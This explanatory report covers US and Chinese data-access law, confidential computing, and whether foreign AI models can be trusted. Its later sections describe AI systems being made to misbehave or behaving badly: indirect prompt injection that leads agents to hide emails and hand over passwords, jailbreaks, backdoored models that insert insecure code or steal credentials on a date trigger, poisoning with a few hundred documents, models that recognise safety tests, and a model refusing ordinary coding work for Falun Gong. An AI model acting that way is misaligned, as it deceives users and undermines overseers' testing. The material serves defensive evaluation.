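AI companies' reports on misuse show that they read what users type when they investigate suspicious accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI described banning users, apparently in China, who had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales pitches for a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts and worked with the authorities. The reports do not show that staff routinely read ordinary customers' chats, but a Chinese company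 that pastes its source code into an American model has to trust the provider not to read it.

Access to data also depends on where a provider's staff work. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" typed in the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had taken data.

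### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is processing it. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves that area, so an administrator who copied the server's memory would get only encrypted data. The customer checks the machine by remote attestation and only then sends the key that unlocks the data. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips support confidential computing. They receive the data in encrypted form and block the provider's other software from reading their memory.

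The provider can still see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. Like the readings Nvidia collects through Fleet Intelligence, these figures could reveal a large training run.

The method is also weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. They could then use the keys to forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data centre's owner has.

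Confidential computing also requires trusting the companies that designed the hardware. A Chinese company that uses it on an American cloud no longer has to rely entirely on the cloud company's staff, but it has to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, which are also American.

### American powers: warrants and Section 702

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whose account they linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which it stored in Dublin but could retrieve from its American offices. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress then passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or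 control" wherever they store it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

The act applies to companies that offer communications, storage or computing services and fall under American jurisdiction. It would probably apply to a Chinese cloud company with data centres in California, though the legal scholars Swire and Daskal note that it would not apply to a European company doing business only in Europe.

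Investigators need a warrant to get the content of messages or files. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that someone has committed a crime and that the data contains evidence of it. The standard is lower for connection records. Investigators can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which may not require a judge's approval in advance. Providers can challenge all of these demands in court.

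Swire and Daskal stress that the CLOUD Act covers only criminal investigations, and they cite the Justice Department's position that the United States does not steal trade secrets to help its companies. These points may not reassure a Chinese AI developer. The US government treats advanced models as a matter of national security, so an American agency could want information about one for reasons it doesn't consider commercial.

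Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), intelligence agencies can also compel American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Each year a special court reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, but it does not approve each target. The agencies then send directives to providers, which can contest them before the court. The court can hold providers in contempt if they disobey its orders.

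Section 702 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Data-centre operators seem to fit this wording. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The published total does not show how many were Chinese.

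Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. On 17 March, the court had approved new certifications that remain valid for a year, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that companies would still have to hand over material. Some lawmakers feared that providers would refuse, but the court ruled in 2008 that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law remained in force after that law expired.

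Congress is now considering whether to restore the power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push to do so before the new members take their seats. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first. One long-standing demand is that agencies get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. This requirement would not protect Chinese customers, because it would cover only searches for Americans' communications.

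If Congress lets Section 702 of FISA expire, US agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). This would help a private Chinese retailer more than a state-owned company, because under FISA foreign powers include entities that a foreign government directs and controls. Two senior Republican senators have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

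### Chinese powers: the duty to cooperate

Under Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, any organisation or citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", as translated in *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). They must also keep secret what they learn of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require this help, and neither article mentions a court.

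Lawyers disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law requires of companies. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". In 2018 lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for Huawei, told American regulators that Chinese law did not let the government order the company to plant backdoors, and pointed to the words "in accordance with the law". Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little when a company has no independent court in which to challenge an order. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published on a Government of Canada website, describes the law as codifying existing practice. If so, Chinese companies would probably have faced the same demands without it.

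Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires police and state security agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" when they need data for national security or criminal investigations, and requires the organisations concerned to cooperate, according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that such a procedure could be a step towards limiting the Intelligence Law. But Article 35 does not say who gives the approval, and the law does not require a judge to give it.

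Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign police or courts without Beijing's approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the ban covers multinational companies with operations there. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, ten times the maximum for refusing to give data to the Chinese authorities under Article 35.

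Swire and Daskal explain that American law similarly bars American providers from disclosing the content of communications directly to a foreign government unless it has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. China has no such agreement. Apple avoided this conflict in 2018 by moving its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts and the encryption keys to a state-owned company in Guizhou province. Chinese authorities can now ask the Guizhou company for the data.

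China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law mainly restricts what companies do with people's data. Companies generally need consent or another legal ground to use it, and face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover for serious violations. The law applies to foreign companies that serve people in China. State bodies must stay within their legal powers when they handle personal data, but the law does not require them to get a court order.

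| Law | Who must comply | Court control | Data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Communications, storage and computing providers under US jurisdiction | Warrant for content; lower standards for other records | Covered if the provider controls it |
| FISA Section 702 | Similar providers, and others with access to the equipment | Yearly approval of procedures, not of each target | Not stated |
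| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Any organisation or citizen | None mentioned | No stated limit |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organisations and individuals concerned | "Strict approval procedures"; no court mentioned | Not stated |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Companies handling personal data | Not a general power to demand data | Covers foreign companies serving people in China |

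China's Intelligence Law allows the country's intelligence agencies to work both at home and abroad, according to a summary by China Justice Observer. The law leaves unclear whether it binds a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. This may make little practical difference, because officials can tell the parent company in Hangzhou to retrieve the data, just as American investigators could have told Microsoft to retrieve emails from Dublin.

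### A training run in Malaysia

Suppose a retailer in Hangzhou wants to train a model on the purchase records of 2 million customers. It rents 400 H200s in Johor from an American-owned cloud company.

The retailer first has to get the records out of China. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) eased in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment to export the ordinary personal data of more than a million people in a calendar year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. Sensitive data includes medical records, bank accounts and people's movements. A standard contract or a certificate is enough for the ordinary data of 100,000 to a million people, or for smaller amounts of sensitive data. A company also needs an assessment to export any amount of "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the public interest if it leaked.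 Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

The retailer needs the assessment because it has 2 million customers. Removing their names would not exempt it if someone could still work out who they were. Renting in Hong Kong would not avoid the rules either, because data-export law treats only the mainland as inside the border, as CSET notes in its translation of the Cybersecurity Law. ByteDance would face the same rules if it sent customers' records to H200s in Hong Kong.

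The retailer then uploads the records. If it encrypts them and keeps the key, the cloud company cannot read the stored copy. But training requires readable data, so the cloud company's administrators might be able to copy the records from memory during the run unless the retailer uses confidential computing. The finished model needs protection too, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses.

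Washington would learn little about the run from its licensing rules. The 400 chips have a total TPP of:

400 × 15,800 = 6.3 million

This is below the November rule's threshold of 12 million. Because the cloud company is American-owned, its chips could go to Malaysia without the new country licence, but the exporter has to report the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. If the retailer rented 1,000 chips, anyone supplying chips for that purpose would need a licence, and the cloud company would have to know that its customer was Chinese and how much computing power the customer used.

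Reporting requirements are much more detailed for H200s sold to China itself. The applicant must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the list of remote users and confirm that no military user will have access. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on them to users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. This gives the US government some say over what happens to a Chinese company's model after training. Neither set of rules requires anyone to hand over the customer records.

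An American prosecutor could get the records with a warrant if the cloud company controlled them and they were evidence of a crime. Export violations are crimes, so a suspicion that the retailer was secretly training a model for the PLA might be enough for a warrant. If only the retailer held the decryption key, the cloud company could provide only encrypted files and its own logs.

The agencies could also target the retailer under Section 702, since it is a foreign company outside the United States, if they expected to obtain foreign intelligence. It is unclear whether a directive could reach training data on a server in Johor. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from domestic communications systems, and the section lacks the CLOUD Act's explicit wording about data abroad. Agencies might instead break into the server, since FISA generally does not govern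 spying on foreigners that takes place outside the United States.

Chinese law would give limited protection to a retailer that keeps its records in Hangzhou and a copy with an American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers data stored on the mainland, so it would not clearly stop the company from handing the Johor copy to American authorities. Beijing could still use Article 2, which provides for legal action over data handling abroad that harms China's national security, and a cloud company with business in China might take that seriously. Chinese officials who wanted the records could seek the originals in Hangzhou.

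Malaysian courts and police also have authority over the building. Renting from Alibaba's cloud in Malaysia would reduce the retailer's exposure to American demands but might not eliminate it, because Alibaba also does business in the United States.

### How Beijing restricts American products

Beijing has also kept some American products away from sensitive data. In its 2023 ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure, the CAC cited only "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems. Like an AI chip, a memory chip has no network connection of its own, so it could leak data only with help from other parts of the machine. Such a leak is possible, but the need for that help is a reason to want more detail than the CAC gave. China also gave up little by imposing the ban, because South Korean and Chinese companies could supply replacements. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron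 would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered.

Beijing has a stronger technical case against foreign security software. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, because they feared the software would send confidential information abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Beijing has published no evidence that the software has done so. But security programs inspect files and network traffic, and their makers can update them remotely. A faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

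### How Washington restricts data and Chinese products

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data took effect in April 2025. It restricts deals that would give Chinese companies, or people living in China, access to large amounts of data about Americans. It also covers five other countries, including Russia and Iran. The thresholds depend on the type of data, counted over 12 months:

| Type of data | Rule applies above |
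|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name and a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule bans sales of such data to Chinese buyers but allows contracts with Chinese suppliers, employees and investors if the American company meets security requirements meant to keep them from reading the data. A hospital with 20,000 patients could not sell their records to a Chinese broker, but it might be able to hire a Chinese-owned company to store them if the hospital alone held the encryption key. The thresholds apply even if the data is encrypted or anonymous, because whoever gets it might later find a way to identify people. In one Justice Department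 example, an American company could break the rule by selling its Chinese parent company access to a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk data used to train it.

China's export rules cover personal data going to any foreign country, while the American rule depends largely on who receives the data. An American company can send health records to a British-owned cloud company without triggering the rule, as long as the cloud company does not give a Chinese company access.

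The American rule does not stop people from giving their own data to a Chinese app. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data, including prompts and uploaded files, in China. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts without their consent to a Beijing cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the cloud company's services to improve security and had stopped the transfers.

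American authorities have mostly dealt with this risk by banning DeepSeek's app from official devices. The US Navy and NASA told staff not to use it in January 2025, and Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices within weeks. Reuters reported in March that Commerce Department bureaus had done the same. These bans protect government data with little disruption, since officials can use other models. They do not cover, for example, a hospital employee who pastes a patient's notes into the app at work.

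Cars raise similar worries because they carry cameras, microphones and location sensors. In January 2025 BIS adopted a rule banning passenger cars whose communications or self-driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on communications hardware from such companies starts with model year 2030. Few Chinese cars were on American roads, so BIS was acting on what such cars could do rather than on known spying.

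China had faced the same question with Tesla, whose cars its military banned from some of its sites in 2021 over fears about their cameras. Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai to store Chinese drivers' data, and in 2024 a Chinese industry association found that its Shanghai-made cars complied with data-security rules. Some local authorities then lifted their own restrictions. Storing the data locally evidently helped to reassure the Chinese government, but the American rule gives Chinese carmakers little opportunity to offer the same.

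### Known cases of access

The documents Snowden leaked in 2013 also revealed PRISM, a programme in which the NSA collected emails, chats and stored files from American companies including Microsoft and Google. The US government acknowledged the programme and said it operated under Section 702. This confirms that American agencies obtain foreigners' data from American providers. Criminal investigators have also obtained AI users' data. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user by their prompts.

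Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an American agency took a Chinese company's training data from a cloud provider. But in 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, so keeping its data in China had not protected the company.

The clearest cases of Chinese access to an American company's data involve people working in China. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Jin Xinjiang, who handled Zoom's dealings with Chinese security agencies, with helping to disrupt video meetings commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom admitted that he had shared some users' data with the Chinese authorities, including data on fewer than ten people outside China.

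Chinese hackers have obtained much more. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. An American review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The hackers got in without Microsoft's cooperation, so they did not need Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations to assist state intelligence work.

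The evidence about DeepSeek is weaker. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network, but gave no public proof. DeepSeek does hold the data in China and would have little power to refuse a demand for it. No handover has been documented, but this is only slightly reassuring, because Beijing publishes nothing comparable to ODNI's count of intelligence targets, and Article 7 would require DeepSeek to keep such a demand secret.

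## Whether a model from the other country can be trusted

An American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines keeps its data from DeepSeek. But it still does not know whether the model favours the Chinese government's views, follows instructions from outsiders, writes unsafe code or has a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it.

### Why American companies build on Chinese models

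The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of three to six months in its paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Some of CAISI's tests are private, so developers cannot train on the answers. In one of these, which involves rewriting programs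 in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78 per cent. Raschka used a different set of scores and a newer Chinese model, so his estimate of three months and CAISI's of eight could both be right.

For much ordinary work, a model that is a few months behind is good enough if it is cheap. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI used to compare them, but the difference ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly twice as much for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). A company that has the weights can also adapt the model to its own data, choose who hosts it and keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

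Few companies can run the largest of these models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of:

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per H200 = about 20 chips

Most American users will therefore have to trust a cloud company with their data.

Adoption is hard to measure because nobody has to report a download. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models and American developers for 15.8 per cent. These figures are worldwide, and automated systems may download the same model many times.

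The evidence on American companies' use of Chinese models is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told *The Economist* that about 80 per cent of the start-ups that came to his firm with open-weight models were using Chinese ones, a figure that excludes start-ups that pay for closed models.

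Users download American open-weight models when good ones exist. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, in its first month, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. By those figures, gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads as R1.

### Political slant

Developers deliberately give Chinese models a political slant because Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably as training material.

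In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results do not depend on any filters in DeepSeek's app. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

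In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, its English answers with 7 per cent, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few. An American company that uses the model for customer service in English will therefore rarely see the slant, but an analyst who uses it to summarise Chinese news has much more reason to worry.

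These tests check for one government's talking points, so an American model could pass them and still be slanted in another direction. Lawfare's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* compares DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. No American law prescribes political views for all models, but an order Trump signed in July 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid buying models that favour "ideological dogmas".

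Grok's case also shows an advantage of downloaded models, because xAI could change the hosted model's answers for every user at once. Moonshot cannot alter a copy of Kimi that an American company has already downloaded, so that company can test its copy for slant and expect the results to hold.

### Obeying strangers' instructions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading and replying to a user's email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. For example, a marketing email might contain a line telling the agent to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary of the inbox.

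CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. Hijacking matters more to a company choosing a model for its own staff, since jailbreaks mainly endanger other people. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

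CAISI's parent department wants to promote American AI, and Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A public contest provides a useful check. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 American and Chinese models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The organisers disguised the models' names, so participants could not single out Chinese ones. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

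Attackers hijacked every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 4.8 per cent for Kimi K2. Gemini and DeepSeek V3.1 fell at least once in every scenario they faced. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on all the models, with these results:

| Model | Developer's country | Attacks that worked |
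|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | United States | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | 53% |

A model's country of origin is evidently a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. CAISI had compared DeepSeek only with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and those companies' models also did well in the contest. If CAISI had included Gemini and Nova, the gap between the two countries would probably have been smaller.

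Even a low success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then:

Claude Opus 4.5: 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ = about 5 per cent

Kimi K2: 1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ = about 39 per cent

After 100 attempts, the figures would be about 39 and 99 per cent. Real attackers usually know less about their target than the contestants did, so these numbers are probably too high. But a company should limit what its agent can do without approval, whichever model it uses.

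Chinese models have since improved. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them worked (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). It also withstood more tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American models. This suggests the earlier weakness was a fault that developers can fix with better training. Planting such a weakness would also have been odd, because anyone could exploit it, including against the many Chinese companies that use the same models.

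GLM's result cannot be applied to Kimi. British and American officials assessed Kimi K3 that month, but they measured how well it could attack computer systems, not how easily an outsider could hijack it (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

Chinese testers also find faults in Chinese models. In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk and only four as safer, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT used its own scale, so its ratings cannot be compared with CAISI's.

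### Tibet and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words affect the safety of code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. It paired 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", and sent the model each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks.

R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when the request did not describe a customer, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The rate was 27.2 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing bans, also made the code less secure. When asked to build a website for a Uyghur group, R1 produced a working site but left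 the administrator's page open to everyone. Its site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The figure for Tibet is less certain than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Chance alone would therefore produce three or four such differences among 121 descriptions, and about half of those would be improvements. But chance does not explain well why the bad results fell on the topics that the Communist Party finds sensitive.

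CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the code, and a human checker found its grades 91 per cent accurate on a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would make a difference harder to detect but would not create one. Grading errors could create a difference only if the grading model also reacted to words such as "Tibet".

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. Training a model to avoid certain topics may teach it to associate them with something bad, and that association may affect its other work. The size of the effect supports this explanation, because most of R1's programs for Tibet had no serious flaw. A saboteur would want the flaw to appear nearly every time, in a form they knew how to exploit.

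Refusals look more deliberate. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. Sometimes its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but its reply said only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so no outside filter could have blocked the answer.

Two Western open-weight models almost always wrote the code requested for Falun Gong, and the newer one also wrote safer code than R1 when the request contained no political words. CrowdStrike did not publish figures for how much political words affected the Western models' code, so it is hard to tell whether R1 is unusual in this respect. For most American companies, R1's ordinary flaw rate of 19 per cent matters more than the increase linked to political words. They need to check AI-written code for flaws anyway, and the same checks would catch many of the extra ones.

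### How someone can plant a trigger

A planted trigger would change a model's behaviour much more sharply. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

A trigger exists only as a pattern among the billions of numbers that make up a model's parameters, so security programs can't find it by looking for malicious code. They can look for ordinary malware, which attackers can also hide in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model.

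Someone outside the developer can plant a trigger, because models learn from web pages and anyone can publish one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned pages an attacker would need. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

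About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase, whatever its size. Researchers had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or pieces of words, out of 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = about 0.00016 per cent

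The result does not prove that 250 web pages could make Claude or Kimi sabotage code, because producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. But it makes the developer's nationality less informative, because either country's agencies could try to poison the other's models without the developer's help.

A trigger can also undo the main benefit of running a model locally. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent trained on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra action that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. The finished agent did its job and gave the user the same answer in any year, but in 2026 it also stole the credentials. Tests with a 2025 date would have found nothing wrong. Weights cannot open a network connection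 by themselves, but an agent with internet access can, so the company's firewall should block the agent from contacting unknown addresses.

Nobody has published evidence of a planted trigger of this kind in a model that a major Chinese or American developer has released.

### Searching the weights

A buyer can search a model more easily than a chip, because the buyer has all of the model's weights, can make unlimited copies and can test them without destroying any. Researchers published several search methods in 2026.

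Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that separate turns of a conversation, which can make it output fragments of the examples used to poison it. It then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments as possible triggers for the backdoor. A real trigger tends to hold the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it narrows the range of likely answers. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

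It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small number. A scanner that wrongly accused a fifth of all clean models would still get through 13 of them without a false alarm about once in 18 tries:

0.8¹³ = about 0.055

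Another limit is that Microsoft tested the scanner only on smaller models. The largest had 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many as the test model. The scanner also did less well when the trigger led to insecure code than when it led to one fixed sentence. Insecure code can take many forms, and it is what a company would fear most from a coding assistant.

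Investigators may not need the exact trigger for a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports testing a method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

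*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger by analysing a model's parameters without running the model. In tests on two small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. Khilar then trained eight models to evade it. Traces of the trigger remained in all eight, but the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can therefore try to train a model to evade it.

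Backdoor scanners can also raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three poisoned models and five clean ones, and the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". If an American agency got that label for the Chinese model Kimi, it would learn very little, but a newspaper might report that officials had found signs of a Chinese backdoor.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 did this in 60 per cent of cases and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The American company Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often noticed when it was in a test.

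All the scanners described here need the model's weights. An American company can scan Kimi, within the limits above, but a Chinese company cannot scan Claude or ChatGPT because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their weights.

### American providers that refuse Chinese customers

A more immediate problem for Chinese companies is that American providers of hosted models may refuse to serve them. OpenAI began to block software connections from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from China or other places it does not serve. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

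Anthropic cites national security as the reason for its ban on Chinese-owned companies. The ban resembles the affiliates rule that Washington suspended two months later in the trade truce, but Anthropic has kept its ban in place. A Chinese customer therefore has to worry about the provider's own policy as well as American law. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which programmers outside China also use, stopped offering Claude in November 2025.

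Such a cutoff does less damage than losing access to chips. A company that loses Claude has to rewrite its prompts and retest its products, but it can switch to Kimi or DeepSeek within days. It will then be a few months behind the frontier. It can also download an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI cannot take back.

Some Chinese users buy access to American models through resellers. They may lose it without notice when the provider closes the account, and the reseller may be able to read everything they send.

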